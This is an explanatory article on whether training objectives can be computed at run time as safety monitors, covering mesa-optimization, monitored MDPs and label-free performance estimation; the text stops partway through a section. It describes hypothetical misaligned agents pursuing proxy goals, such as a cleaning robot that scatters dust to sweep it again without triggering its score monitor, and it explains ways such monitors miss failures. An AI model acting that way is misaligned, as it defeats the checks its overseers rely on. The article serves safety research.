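# Training objectives that cannot be computed at run time: labels, expert actions, simulator state and hindsight

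## The proposal to use a training score as a run-time safeguard

A training objective is the quantity that a learning algorithm raises or lowers when it trains a machine-learning system. It may be a loss, which measures error and should go down, or an expected sum of rewards, which should go up. Engineers choose the objective instead of writing the system's behaviour by hand, and the algorithm adjusts the system's parameters until its behaviour scores well. This happens at design time, when engineers train and test the system. At run time, or deployment, the trained system acts in the world, and usually nothing computes the objective any more.

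Some safety proposals call for a monitor that computes the training score on live behaviour and raises an alarm if the score falls too low. A simpler fallback behaviour, such as braking to a stop, would then take over. The idea is attractive because the training objective already defines good behaviour in working code, so nobody has to invent a second definition. But some of the inputs that code used during training may be missing on a public road.

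### A driving policy and a walking robot

A policy is the trained function that turns observations into actions. A driving policy, for example, receives camera images, the car's speed and a planned route, and outputs steering and acceleration. One drive is an episode, a single run of a task from start to end. Engineers could train this policy by recording human drivers and penalising every difference between the policy's steering and the human's. The human driver is then the expert, the person or program whose actions the policy learns to copy. Engineers could also train the policy in a simulated town with a reward at each step, giving points for progress along the route and deducting many for a collision.

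The other example is the controller of a walking robot. It reads the joint angles and body tilt, and sends new targets to the motors many times a second. An episode is one walk, which ends when the robot falls or reaches a time limit. A plausible reward adds points for moving at the commanded speed and subtracts them for wasted motor effort and falling. Much of the training can take place in simulation, where falls cause no damage.

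The reward rₜ is the score for the single step t. The return adds up the rewards from that step to the end of the episode, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + … (up to the last step)

The return looks forward. A monitor in the middle of a walk cannot do that, and can only add up the rewards that the robot has already collected:

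Sₜ = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ

Training usually aims to maximize the *expected* return, an average over many possible episodes. A robot in use has data only from the part of its current episode that is already over. Much of the disagreement about the proposal comes from the difference between the expected return and the sum of rewards so far in that one episode.

### The 2019 exchange

A reader made the proposal in 2019, in a comment on a forum post about a worry that arises when a trained model is itself an optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had examined such models, which search through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an internal objective. The *base objective* is the criterion by which the learning algorithm chose this model over other possible models; in reinforcement learning, which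 trains on rewards, it is generally the expected return. The *mesa-objective* is the criterion by which the model, if it is an optimizer, chooses between its own possible outputs. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".) In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger described the mesa-objective more loosely, as the objective "that your model learns to try to follow internally".

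Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, and the two can differ. In a toy example from the paper, an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An objective that gives 1 for reaching anything red produces the same scores on those mazes, so the scores don't show which objective the agent has learned. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may head competently for the red objects.

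The authors also published the paper as a series of forum posts, and the comment stands under the third of these, dated 4 June 2019, by evhub, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), *The Inner Alignment Problem* ("evhub" is Hubinger's user name). Inner alignment is their name for the problem of making the mesa-objective agree with the base objective. Outer alignment is the older problem of making the base objective agree with what the programmers want. On the simplifying assumption that the model finds the best policy for its own objective, they write the relationship like this:

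θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ is the model's parameters and π_θ is the policy they produce. The learning algorithm picks the θ whose policy scores best on O_base, which may be the negative of a loss, a discounted sum of future rewards or some other measure of fitness. O_mesa does not appear in that first expression, because the algorithm selects for behaviour and only indirectly for whatever objective produces it.

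Hubinger and colleagues add that once training is over, the system's outputs no longer depend on the base objective. The red-seeking agent goes on seeking red however badly the base objective would rate it, because nobody is computing the base objective any longer. The commenter's suggestion amounts to switching it back on. The commenter found the paper's risks entirely plausible but its analysis too pessimistic, and reasoned roughly as follows:

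1. The base objective must be computable at design time, since otherwise the learning algorithm could not use it to choose between candidates. (What the programmers really want need not be computable at all.)
2. If it is computable at design time, it should typically be computable at run time too.
3. So while a trained system drives a car, on a real road or in a racing game, the base objective can score the driving.
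4. When the score is very low, a safety protocol can step in and, for example, stop the car.
5. Engineers can calibrate what counts as "very low" on the scores that the same objective gave over the training set.

The commenter made an exception for objectives that people create by hand-labelling every training example, but this looked like a special case. The commenter expected the base objective to be perfectly computable in the real world for many economically relevant systems, especially those that plan sequences of actions towards a goal.

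If the steps hold, the scheme has an advantage over trying to read a mesa-objective out of a network, because nobody needs to know what the mesa-objective is or whether there is one. (According to the paper, many trained models are not optimizers.) In the blue-door maze, the agent would keep scoring zero and the monitor would raise the alarm, as it would if a smeared camera lens caused the low scores.

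Another participant replied that the scheme fails because computing the base objective during deployment probably requires running the model, letting it act in the world and then checking how good the action was. The check would therefore come too late to prevent a catastrophic action.

The commenter answered that this objection seemed to assume an objective that gives a single pass or fail at the natural end of a run, such as whether the car avoided crashing or the robot swept every part of the floor. The proposal was about objectives that add up score increments over time. With those, one can compute the score so far at any moment, and monitoring it should automatically reveal many mismatches between the base objective and the mesa-objective. The commenter acknowledged that the method does not predict the long-term consequences of each action and that good performance so far does not guarantee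 good performance in the next minute, but considered bad performance so far a very useful warning.

### How far the rejoinder reaches

Each participant is right about some cases, depending on whether the score's increments shrink before the harm or only when it occurs. Suppose a knee joint of the walking robot begins to wear. The robot falls behind its commanded speed and its motors work harder, so it receives slightly less reward at every step, perhaps for minutes before it falls. The running score Sₜ lags behind its usual course early enough for a fallback to sit the robot down. Now suppose the driving policy fails to respond to a child about to step out from behind a parked van. The car makes good progress and has an excellent running score until the step in which it hits the child, when the deduction is applied. An objective that adds up step by step can still put nearly all of its information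 about a disaster into the step where the disaster happens, so the rejoinder holds only if the increments shrink before the harm.

Even a score that tracks the right event may come late. Evhub and colleagues describe an environment in which pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, with a base objective that depends only on the lamp. Suppose the trained system has learned to pursue button presses, and somebody disconnects the lamp after deployment. The monitor would detect the problem only ten seconds after the first useless press. That delay hardly matters with a lamp, but a car travelling at 30 metres per second on a motorway would cover 300 metres in that time.

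Whether the monitor catches a misaligned robot also depends on what the score counts. One of the post's cleaning robots has learned to maximise the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor, so when it gets the chance it scatters the dust back and sweeps again. If the base objective measures how clean the floor is at each moment, the score drops every time the robot scatters the dust. If it awards a point for each patch swept, which is the incremental kind of objective the commenter had in mind, the score rises and the monitor raises no alarm. Another robot has learned to get dust into its vacuum cleaner and uses the soil in a potted plant as a source. A score that measures only the floor does not take the plant into account.

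The step-by-step design that makes a score available early can therefore make it a poor measure of behaviour. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* argues more generally that a loss function does not have to directly and robustly reflect what its designers want, because its purpose is to shape the system. If that is correct, an objective can train a good policy and still be a poor measure of any particular action. The walking robot that lurches sideways to avoid a toddler loses points for speed and effort, so a monitor that uses only the training reward would count the lurch against it.

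### Inputs that exist only at design time

These limits affect how useful a score is once it is available. The second step of the argument has a more basic problem, which is that the score may not be available at all. Apart from the exception for hand-labelled data, both participants assumed that the score could be computed in deployment, if only after the action. But the first step shows only that the objective could be computed where training took place, using everything available there. Elsewhere, the inputs to the same formula may be missing. A score is computable at run time if the running system can obtain it from what it has sensed and done so far, early enough to act on it.

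The red-door maze fails this test outside the simulator. "Reached a door" is trivial to compute in a program that placed the doors, but in a real building something has to recognise a door. The engineers could train a recogniser to supply a run-time estimate, which is a prediction from available inputs of a score that the system cannot compute exactly. But if they trained it on the same mazes, it may well have learned that doors are red things. The agent would then walk up to a red cupboard and the monitor would award it a point. Evhub and colleagues make the closely related observation that when a model learns to predict the base objective, several different predictions about situations outside the training data are compatible with that data.

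Four kinds of input are likely to go missing in this way:

- A **label** is the correct answer for one input, supplied from outside the system, such as a person's outline of every cyclist in a camera image; no annotator sits in the car to draw it while the car drives.
- An **expert's action** is what the human driver did in the recorded situation, and once the policy has replaced the driver there is no second steering angle to compare with its own.
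- **Privileged state** consists of facts that a simulator knows exactly and the deployed system does not sense, such as the friction of the ground under the robot's foot or the position of a pedestrian behind a van.
- **Hindsight** is information that exists only after the action or the episode it is used to judge, such as whether the drive ended without a crash.

The commenter's exception covers the first of these. The others are common too, since copying experts and training in simulators are ordinary ways to produce a driving policy or a walking controller. Privileged state can also enter training through the critic, a network that estimates the return and helps to train the policy. In that case the reward may be computable at run time even though the critic's estimate is not.

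To explain their subject, evhub and colleagues compare training with biological evolution, where reproductive fitness is the base objective and human brains are the product. A child who cared only about fitness, they write, would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. No monitor in the child's head could compute fitness in time to prevent the injury, because fitness is known only in hindsight. Pain can serve as a warning because it is a different signal, much easier to compute, that correlated well enough with fitness in the ancestral environment.

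Some terms of a training objective can be computed at run time even when others cannot. The driving policy's car continuously measures its own speed, so it can still compute a penalty for speeding on a road with a known limit, but not a penalty for passing too close to a pedestrian its cameras cannot see.

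## How to sort an objective by the information it needs

Engineers have to check each term of an objective separately, because a running system may be able to compute the speeding penalty but not the pedestrian one. Whether a term can be computed also depends on the machine. A better foot sensor on the walking robot can let it compute a term that it couldn't before, without any change to the formula.

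### The procedure

1. Write the objective out in full, exactly as the training code computes it.
2. Split it into the terms that the code adds together.
3. List the inputs of each term.
4. For each input, ask who or what supplies it at run time, when it arrives and how accurate it is.

Take a made-up reward for the walking robot:

rₜ = −(vₜ − vₜ*)² − 0.01·uₜ² − cₜ

Here vₜ is the robot's speed, vₜ* is the commanded speed, and uₜ is the command sent to the motors, simplified to a single number. The last input, cₜ, is 1 if the side of a foot strikes something during the step and 0 otherwise. In training, the simulator supplies all four values exactly. On the real robot, the control software already has vₜ* and uₜ before the motors move. It estimates vₜ from the joint angles and an accelerometer, which gives a slightly wrong value a few milliseconds late. If the only foot sensor is under the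 sole, nothing supplies cₜ.

The names in training code can hide these differences. A term called "effort" may use the controller's command, which is available before the action, or the torque the motor produces, which is available only afterwards and only if the robot can measure it.

Each term ends up with one of five results:

| Result | When the value is available | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | As soon as the policy proposes the action | A penalty on sudden changes in steering |
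| During the episode | Shortly after the action, from the system's own sensors | A reward for walking at the commanded speed |
| After the episode | When the drive or walk is over | A bonus for arriving by noon |
| Only with outside help | When a person or an external instrument answers | A passenger's rating of the ride |
| Never | At no time | A penalty that uses the exact friction under each foot, which only a simulator knows |

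An objective usually cannot be computed until its last input arrives, though sometimes the earlier inputs are enough to determine its value. For example, if a car earns a bonus for arriving by noon, the bonus cannot be computed at 11:30 while the car is still driving. If the car is still driving at 12:01, the bonus must be zero, and this can be computed before the car's arrival time is available.

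When one term is missing, the others can still be useful. In the robot's reward, cₜ can only lower the score, so the sum of the speed and effort terms is an upper limit on the full score. If that sum is −12 and the alarm threshold is −10, the full score must also be below the threshold. If the sum is −5, the full score could be above or below the threshold, because the robot may have struck its feet any number of times.

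### A formal test

A reward often depends on more than the system can sense. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes an agent that perceives only its field of view in a three-dimensional world, while the full state includes the position and velocity of everything around it. In *PriPG-RL* (2026), the reward is a function of the full state, and several states may produce the same observation. The system can still compute the reward if those states all earn the same one. For example, the walking robot can compute its effort penalty without knowing which room it is in.

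Let Iₜ be everything the system has sensed and done up to time t. The whole record matters because two camera images may show how fast a cyclist is moving, which a single image does not. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly distinguishes a naive policy, which uses only the latest observation, from an improved one, which estimates the state from the full sequence of observations and actions.

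A term g is computable at time t if it is a function of Iₜ, meaning that g has the same value in any two situations that leave the system with the same record. The test for whether a term is computable before the action counts the proposed action as part of the record. The tests for the later results use the record as it will stand later in the episode or at its end, and then add whatever an outside person or instrument could supply. A term that fails all of these tests belongs in the last row of the table.

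When g is not a function of Iₜ, the system can only estimate it. For any guess k, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(g − k)² | Iₜ] = Var(g | Iₜ) + (E[g | Iₜ] − k)²

The guess k affects only the second part, which is zero when k = E[g | Iₜ], the average of g over all situations that fit the record. This average therefore minimizes the mean squared error. The remaining error is Var(g | Iₜ), which no calculation from the same record can reduce.

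Suppose the robot stumbles slightly and, given its sensor readings, there is a 0.3 chance that the side of a foot struck something. The penalty is −1 if it did and 0 if it did not. The best estimate is 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 0 = −0.3, and the variance is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. The typical error is the square root of the variance, about 0.46, which is larger than the estimate's magnitude of 0.3. The penalty is never −0.3, so the estimate is better suited to totals than to judging a single step.

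The accuracy of an estimated total depends heavily on whether the errors at different steps are independent. Over 100 such steps, the estimated total is −30. If the errors are independent, the typical error of that total is about 4.6. But if the robot is dragging something that touches the foot either at every step or at none, the true total is −100 or 0, and the typical error is about 46.

The system also has to estimate the 0.3. A common approach is to maintain a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden state given the record so far. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likens this to Kalman filtering, a standard way of estimating quantities such as position and speed from noisy measurements. If the system wrongly estimates the chance at 0.05, the formula above adds (0.3 − 0.05)² = 0.0625 to the expected squared error. Better training can remove that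 added error, but not the 0.21, which requires a better sensor or an outside answer.

Strictly, the speed term also fails the test, because no sensor measures speed perfectly. In practice, the term passes if the remaining error is small compared with the drop in score that the monitor should detect. Noise can also bias the score. Suppose the commanded speed is 1.0 metres per second, and the robot's best estimate of its own speed is 0.9, with a typical error of 0.1. Putting 0.9 into the formula gives a penalty of 0.01. The expected penalty is 0.02, because the formula squares the difference in speed, so the typical error adds 0.1 squared, or 0.01, on average. A monitor that puts estimated speeds straight into the training formula will therefore overrate the robot's walking.

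### The average and the single run

So far the test has covered the terms of a reward. The objective itself is the expected return, and its standard form, as given for example in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026), is

J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ·rₜ]

where π is the policy. Even if the car can compute every reward exactly, one drive gives only one sample of the return that J(π) averages.

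Rare disasters make the difference large. Suppose an ordinary drive earns 100 points, a crash deducts 10,000, and the policy crashes once in 1,000 drives, for an average of 90 points. If worn tyres double the crash rate, the average falls to 80, yet 998 drives out of 1,000 still score exactly 100. A company could pool the scores of a whole fleet, but at the original crash rate it would need about 4,000 drives to bring the standard error of the average down to 5 points, half the drop. Conversely, a robot may get a terrible score on one walk because a passer-by shoved it, although its policy is as good as ever.

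Engineers should also sort only the quantities in the objective, not everything in the training code, because a critic's hidden inputs do not make the reward unavailable at run time.

### Rewards that exist but stay hidden

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. At each step an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. The model assumes that the agent sees every reward. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. The paper's example is a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors in the home. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, nobody reprimands it, but the spill is just as bad as if the owner had seen it.

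In a monitored Markov decision process, the environment always produces a reward rₜ, and a separate process determines what the agent sees of it. Parisi and colleagues call that process the monitor. "Reward monitor" is a safer name here, because its job is to reveal rewards and not to raise alarms. It has a state sᵐₜ, such as whether the owner is at home, and the agent may have actions aᵐₜ that affect it, such as asking for feedback. The monitor function M then produces what the agent sees:

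r̂ₜ ~ M(rₜ, sᵐₜ, aᵐₜ)

The result is either a number or ⊥, which means "unobservable". The reward monitor can also give its own reward, often a small penalty for being monitored. The agent aims to maximise the discounted sum of the monitor's reward and the true environment reward, including any environment reward it never sees.

Unobserved rewards differ from sparse rewards. An agent with sparse rewards receives zero at most steps, but it sees each zero and learns that nothing good or bad happened. An agent that receives ⊥ doesn't learn this. Unobserved rewards also differ from hidden states. In the usual model with hidden states, the agent receives the reward but cannot fully observe its surroundings. In a monitored process, it observes its state but may not see the reward. Parisi and colleagues note that a task can have both hidden states and unobserved rewards. A driving policy on a public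 road faces both.

A three-location example from the same paper shows the error that treating ⊥ as zero can cause. A round trip between A and B loses 10 points on one leg and gains 2 on the other. A round trip between B and C loses 1 and gains 1, so it is the better choice. The agent observes a reward only if it requests it. If it counts unobserved rewards as zero, it can request the reward only on the leg that gains 2 and value the trip between A and B at 2 points, when the trip loses 8.

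Parisi and colleagues then tested five ways of handling ⊥ in a grid of nine cells, with 1 point for reaching the goal and a charge of 0.2 for each monitored step. They used a plain version, a version with penalty cells that cost 10 points, and a version in which the agent also had to press a button to switch monitoring on or off. The results were the same across 100 random seeds:

- Agents that counted ⊥ as zero walked straight over the penalty cells with monitoring off, and failed in all three versions.
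- Agents that skipped every step with a hidden reward also failed in all three. They learned to pay for constant monitoring, and in the button version they moved at random whenever it was off.
- Two methods that learned separate values for the environment and the reward monitor solved the first two versions but not the one with the button.
- Agents that learned a reward model, and used its prediction wherever the reward was hidden, found the best policy in all three.

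The first of these failures has a direct counterpart in a run-time safeguard. If the monitor's code adds zero to the running score whenever a penalty is unavailable, the score improves when a sensor fails.

The paper also proves that the reward-model method reaches an optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions and three conditions hold. First, the agent must be able to reach any combination of environment state and monitor state from any other. Second, with unlimited exploration, it must eventually see the reward for every action in every environment state. Third, the reward monitor must be truthful, meaning that it shows either the true reward or ⊥. The proof uses a table of the average reward seen for each state and action. Under the three conditions, these averages approach the true expected rewards, so learning from the table becomes equivalent to learning from the rewards.

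The condition that the agent eventually sees every reward is demanding, because the agent may have no reason to seek out the rewards it hasn't seen. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin near the agent and a large coin at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty. Many exploration methods are optimistic, meaning that they give an untried option a high value until an observed reward lowers it. An optimistic agent takes the near coin without pressing the button, sees no reward, and keeps taking that coin because its estimate of the coin's value stays high. Parisi and colleagues instead send the agent at intervals to the combination of state and action it has tried least, whatever reward it expects there. They prove that this method converges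 to an optimal policy under similar conditions. In tests with five kinds of reward monitor, it was the only method that found the optimal policy in the great majority of runs across all the environments. Hiding non-zero rewards at random half the time was enough to make the optimistic agents settle for worse policies.

### When the reward never appears

In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) address rewards that no amount of exploration will reveal, which none of these guarantees covers. If even one reward is permanently hidden, several versions of the task look identical to the agent, and the best policy may differ between them. They therefore aim for the policy that is best in the worst version, where every permanently hidden reward has its lowest possible value. In their illustration, one path leads to gold bars, another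 to a snake, and a third to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent can never observe which. The agent takes the gold bars, even if the third path leads to the treasure.

Too much pessimism would stop the agent from looking for rewards that are merely hard to see, so the algorithm sets aside some episodes for trying to observe them. The paper gives the first limit on how long learning in such processes can take. With high probability, the number of steps at which the policy falls more than ε short of the worst-case optimum is, leaving out logarithmic factors, at most of the order of

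|S|·|A|·H / (ε³·(1 − γ)⁵·ρ)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the longest episode, and ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. If a reward shows up one time in twenty instead of every time, the limit grows twentyfold. On 48 benchmark tasks the algorithm did better than the 2024 exploration method on 43 and about equally well on the other 5. In a grid where some cells carried a permanently hidden penalty of 10 points, it learned to avoid them. The older method kept entering them, because nothing ever corrected its initial guess about their value.

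Assuming the worst helps an agent that can choose between visible and hidden outcomes, but it helps a safeguard much less. If the walking robot can never detect side contacts, a monitor that assumes the worst deducts 1 point at every step, however well the robot walks, so the deduction is no help in deciding when to stop.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, call a task "hopeless" if any policy could be optimal as far as the agent can tell, as when the agent never sees a reward. A system that started learning only after being deployed where rewards are never visible would be in that position, but one trained beforehand can carry over what it learned when rewards were visible. To test this, they built a simulated robot that waters eight plants in a room, earning 1 point for watering a dry plant and losing 1 for watering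 a wet one. The robot could see its rewards only in the left half of the room, and a neural network learned to predict them from that half alone. The robot watered the plants properly on both sides. The network's mean squared error in the hidden half was 1.004 times that in the visible half, so its predictions were about equally good in both.

They then placed cacti in the hidden half, where the robot loses a point for watering one. The network's training data had included no cacti, and the robot watered them about as often as the plants. The error ratio rose above two billion. That figure exaggerates the change, because rewards in this task only run from −1 to 1, so the ratio could be that large only if the error in the visible half was almost zero. The near-zero error is still troubling for a safeguard, because engineers who checked the reward model only where they could see rewards would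 have found it practically perfect.

One remedy is to train many reward models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 and optimized the policy for the worst case among ten drawn at random. In a test with unfamiliar plants in the hidden half, the original policy had watered one unfamiliar kind more than the others. The new policy watered that kind about a fifth as often, and watered ordinary plants slightly more. This test was easier than the one with the cacti because the visible half now contained cacti, so the models had learned that watering some plants is a mistake.

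Disagreement between models also differs from Var(g | Iₜ) because it reflects a lack of training data, so more data can reduce it. After the robot's stumble, all 500 models might correctly agree on an estimate of −0.3, but the variance would still be 0.21 because the robot has no sensor on the side of its foot.

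## Objectives that need labels

A driving policy usually relies on a detector, a network that finds pedestrians, cars and cyclists in the camera images. Engineers train it with a supervised loss, which compares each output with a label and so cannot be computed on the road. (Self-supervised losses, which take their targets from the sensor data itself, avoid this problem.)

A common choice is the cross-entropy loss:

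L = −ln p(y)

Here y is the correct class and p(y) is the probability the detector gave it. Suppose the detector gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 and "not a pedestrian" 0.1. The loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 if the object is a pedestrian and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 if it isn't. The car's record is the same in both cases, so the car can only estimate the loss.

### What the entropy assumes

An obvious substitute is to average the two possible losses, using the detector's own probabilities as weights:

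0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325

This is the entropy of the detector's output, and the car can compute it immediately. It equals the true average loss if the detector is calibrated, meaning that 90% of the objects to which it gives a probability of 0.9 really are pedestrians. If the true share is q, the average loss is

q × 0.105 + (1 − q) × 2.303

In fog, q might fall to 0.6. The average loss would then be 0.984, about three times the entropy, which would stay at 0.325 because it does not depend on q. If the fog also pushed the detector's probability up to 0.99, the entropy would fall to 0.056 while the average loss rose to about 1.85, and a monitor that used the entropy would show an improvement. The entropy is a good estimate of the average loss only if the detector's probabilities are still right in fog, which is what the monitor is meant to check.

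Like the estimate of the robot's foot-contact penalty, the entropy is a poor guide to a single case, even with perfect calibration. Its typical error here is 0.66.

How badly calibration fails on unfamiliar data depends on the model. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that older image classifiers become markedly worse calibrated on such data, while current ones degrade much less. One reason is that the current models start out underconfident, and unfamiliar data tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, so the two errors partly cancel. A safeguard that depends on this effect will work only if the errors keep cancelling in untested conditions.

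Confidence scores also miss cases in which a detector reports nothing although a person is in the picture, because the detector scores only the objects it reports. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) call these cases silent failures in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*.

### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled images

Confidence is more useful if engineers first compare it with labels. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, do this with a method called average thresholded confidence:

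1. On labelled images, find the confidence threshold at which the share of images above it equals the share that the classifier gets right.
2. On unlabelled images from deployment, use the share above that threshold as the estimate of accuracy.

Suppose a classifier gets 920 of 1,000 labelled images right, and 920 of the same 1,000 have a confidence above 0.7. If only 780 of the next 1,000 images from the road have a confidence above 0.7, the estimated accuracy on them is 78%. The images above the threshold needn't be the ones the classifier got right, since only the totals have to match. So the method can work without calibration, but it assumes that the same threshold also makes the totals match on the new images.

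In tests on corrupted photographs, average confidence differed from the classifier's accuracy by 24.6 percentage points, or by 8.5 points after recalibration on clean labelled images. The thresholded version was off by 3.3 points without recalibration and 2.5 points with it. Its errors also stayed below 6 points on most of the other datasets. They were larger, about 7 to 18 points for the better variant, when the new images showed subtypes missing from the training data, as when a classifier that learned "dog" from some breeds is tested on others.

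Garg and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can work for every change in the data. Even with complete knowledge of the old labelled data and the new unlabelled data, we cannot determine the accuracy on the new data without an assumption that fixes how the new labels depend on the new inputs. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian whenever a certain upright silhouette appears at dusk. In testing, 100 of these silhouettes appeared each day, of which 80 were people and 20 were bollards. Now 200 appear each day. If this is because the car is driving twice as far, 160 of them are people and 80% of the reports are right. If it is because the city has put up 100 new bollards, only 80 are people and 40% of the reports are right. The images could look the same in both cases, and then any score computed from them would be the same too.

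Later methods give better estimates but have the same limit. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve label-free scores by how closely each followed true accuracy across many test sets. The best was the nuclear norm of the table of predicted probabilities, which is high when predictions are confident and spread over many classes. The spread matters because a failing classifier often puts most images into a few classes. On average, the nuclear norm accounted for 98.4% of the variation in accuracy, against 89.1% for average thresholded confidence, which dropped to 40.9% for one network. But the nuclear norm became less reliable when some classes were much rarer than others. This is a problem on a motorway, where a detector that works perfectly may find hundreds of cars and no pedestrians.

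Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show how much depends on the assumed cause of a change. Their example is a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded activity can fall because customers really listen less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because a database fault replaces their activity counts with zeros, which doesn't. One estimator, importance weighting, gives more weight to old labelled customers who resemble the current ones, and assumes that the same recorded activity still implies the same chance of leaving. Another, based on optimal transport, matches current records to old labelled ones and keeps the old labels, which assumes that only the recording has changed. The table gives each method's average error in estimating the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy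 between 0 and 1, in simulated changes:

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When pipeline faults and a population change occurred together, assuming that nothing had changed would have worked better. Leest and colleagues propose instrumenting the data pipeline to show which parts have failed, then reproducing the faults and the population change together on labelled data. This generally improved the estimates. Engineers could take a similar approach with a car. A darker image may come from nightfall or a failing camera, and a diagnostic signal from the camera would help to tell which.

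Object detectors need other scores because they also have to put boxes in the right places. Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative Consensus Score*, run the detector on several altered copies of an image and measure how well the boxes overlap. They report over 90% agreement with measures that use labels. Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, need only one run and compare the final boxes with the overlapping candidates that the detector discarded. They use artificially corrupted images with known labels to fit a formula that converts this comparison into an accuracy estimate. Agreement between boxes is weak evidence about missed objects, because a detector that overlooks a pedestrian in every copy produces no boxes for that pedestrian to compare.

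Most of these methods estimate an average over a batch. At ten images a second, a batch of 1,000 takes 100 seconds to collect, and it holds much less information than 1,000 independent images because consecutive images are so similar. The estimate may show that the detector has got worse since the rain began, but it can't identify individual errors, such as missing a child at the next crossing.

### Monitors trained on known failures

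Engineers can also train a second network, called a monitor, to predict when the detector or classifier will fail. This also needs labels, but only at design time. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) trained a monitor for a classifier of speed-limit signs that was 98% accurate on clean images. They made 25 degraded copies of a set of 4,110 images by combining each of five levels of haze with each of five levels of blur. The classifier's accuracy was at least 70% on 15 of the copies, between 40% and 70% on 7, and below 40% on 3. These three bands corresponded to normal driving, a reduced top speed, and a stop or a handover to a human. The monitor learned to predict the band from a single image, and was right 92% of the time.

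By comparison, a monitor that always predicted the top band would have been right 60% of the time, because 15 of the 25 equal-sized copies belonged there. Vardal and colleagues tested the monitor only on the kinds and levels of haze and blur it had trained on. They also split the images into training and test sets after making the degraded copies, so versions of the same photograph could end up in both. The monitor learned the classifier's average performance at a given level of haze and blur, so its output is little help in telling whether the classifier has misread the sign in front of the car.

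Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, extends the idea to twelve synthetic camera problems, including glare, snow and a blocked lens. A network estimates the severity sᵢ of each problem between 0 and 1, and a formula combines the estimates into a health score:

H = ∏ᵢ (1 − sᵢ)^kᵢ

The exponent kᵢ reflects how dangerous the problem is. A blocked lens has an exponent of 1.84, so at a severity of 0.3 it reduces the score to 0.52, which is in the critical range below 0.6. Image compression has an exponent of 0.76, so the same severity reduces the score only to 0.76. When Aher made the images steadily worse, the health score gave a warning an average of 0.47 severity units before a standard detector failed. The warning time in seconds depends on how fast the problem develops, since fog may thicken over several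 minutes but mud can cover a lens at once.

A monitor of image quality can also stop a car whose detector is working well. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) found a similar problem in a system for landing aircraft. A monitor that rejected unfamiliar images removed many dangerous errors, but it also rejected foggy and noisy images that the landing system could have handled.

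To avoid this, engineers can train a monitor directly on the detector's mistakes. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) marked every image in which a detector had missed an annotated object, and trained a network to recognise those images from the detector's internal activity. Their monitor gave an image with a miss a higher alarm score than an image without one 72% to 91% of the time, depending on the detector and dataset. A monitor that used only confidence scores did so 70% to 85% of the time, and guessing would do so 50% of the time. On the larger and more varied of the two driving datasets, the gain over confidence scores was less than two percentage points. At the chosen alarm thresholds, their monitor overlooked 3% to 21% of the images with a miss.

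Zimmermann and colleagues trained a similar monitor specifically on missed people. The detector alone found 64.3% of the people in ordinary photographs. With the monitor rejecting suspicious images, it found 84.5% of the people in the images that remained. On unfamiliar images, such as sketches, cartoons and scenes in bad weather, it found only 34.2% with the monitor, against 32.8% with a simple method that rejects images unlike the training data. Little of what the monitor had learned from labelled failures carried over to unfamiliar images. The plant-watering robot's reward model failed in much the same way on cacti.

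### Rules that outputs must satisfy

Some errors can be detected without labels because the outputs contradict each other. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) describes how engineers can write short programs to check for such contradictions. One program raises an alarm if a car disappears from a video and reappears a moment later. Others check whether three vehicles occupy nearly the same space, or whether the lidar, a laser distance sensor, has detected a vehicle where the camera has not. Another checks that a heart rhythm classifier does not switch from one diagnosis to another and back within 30 seconds.

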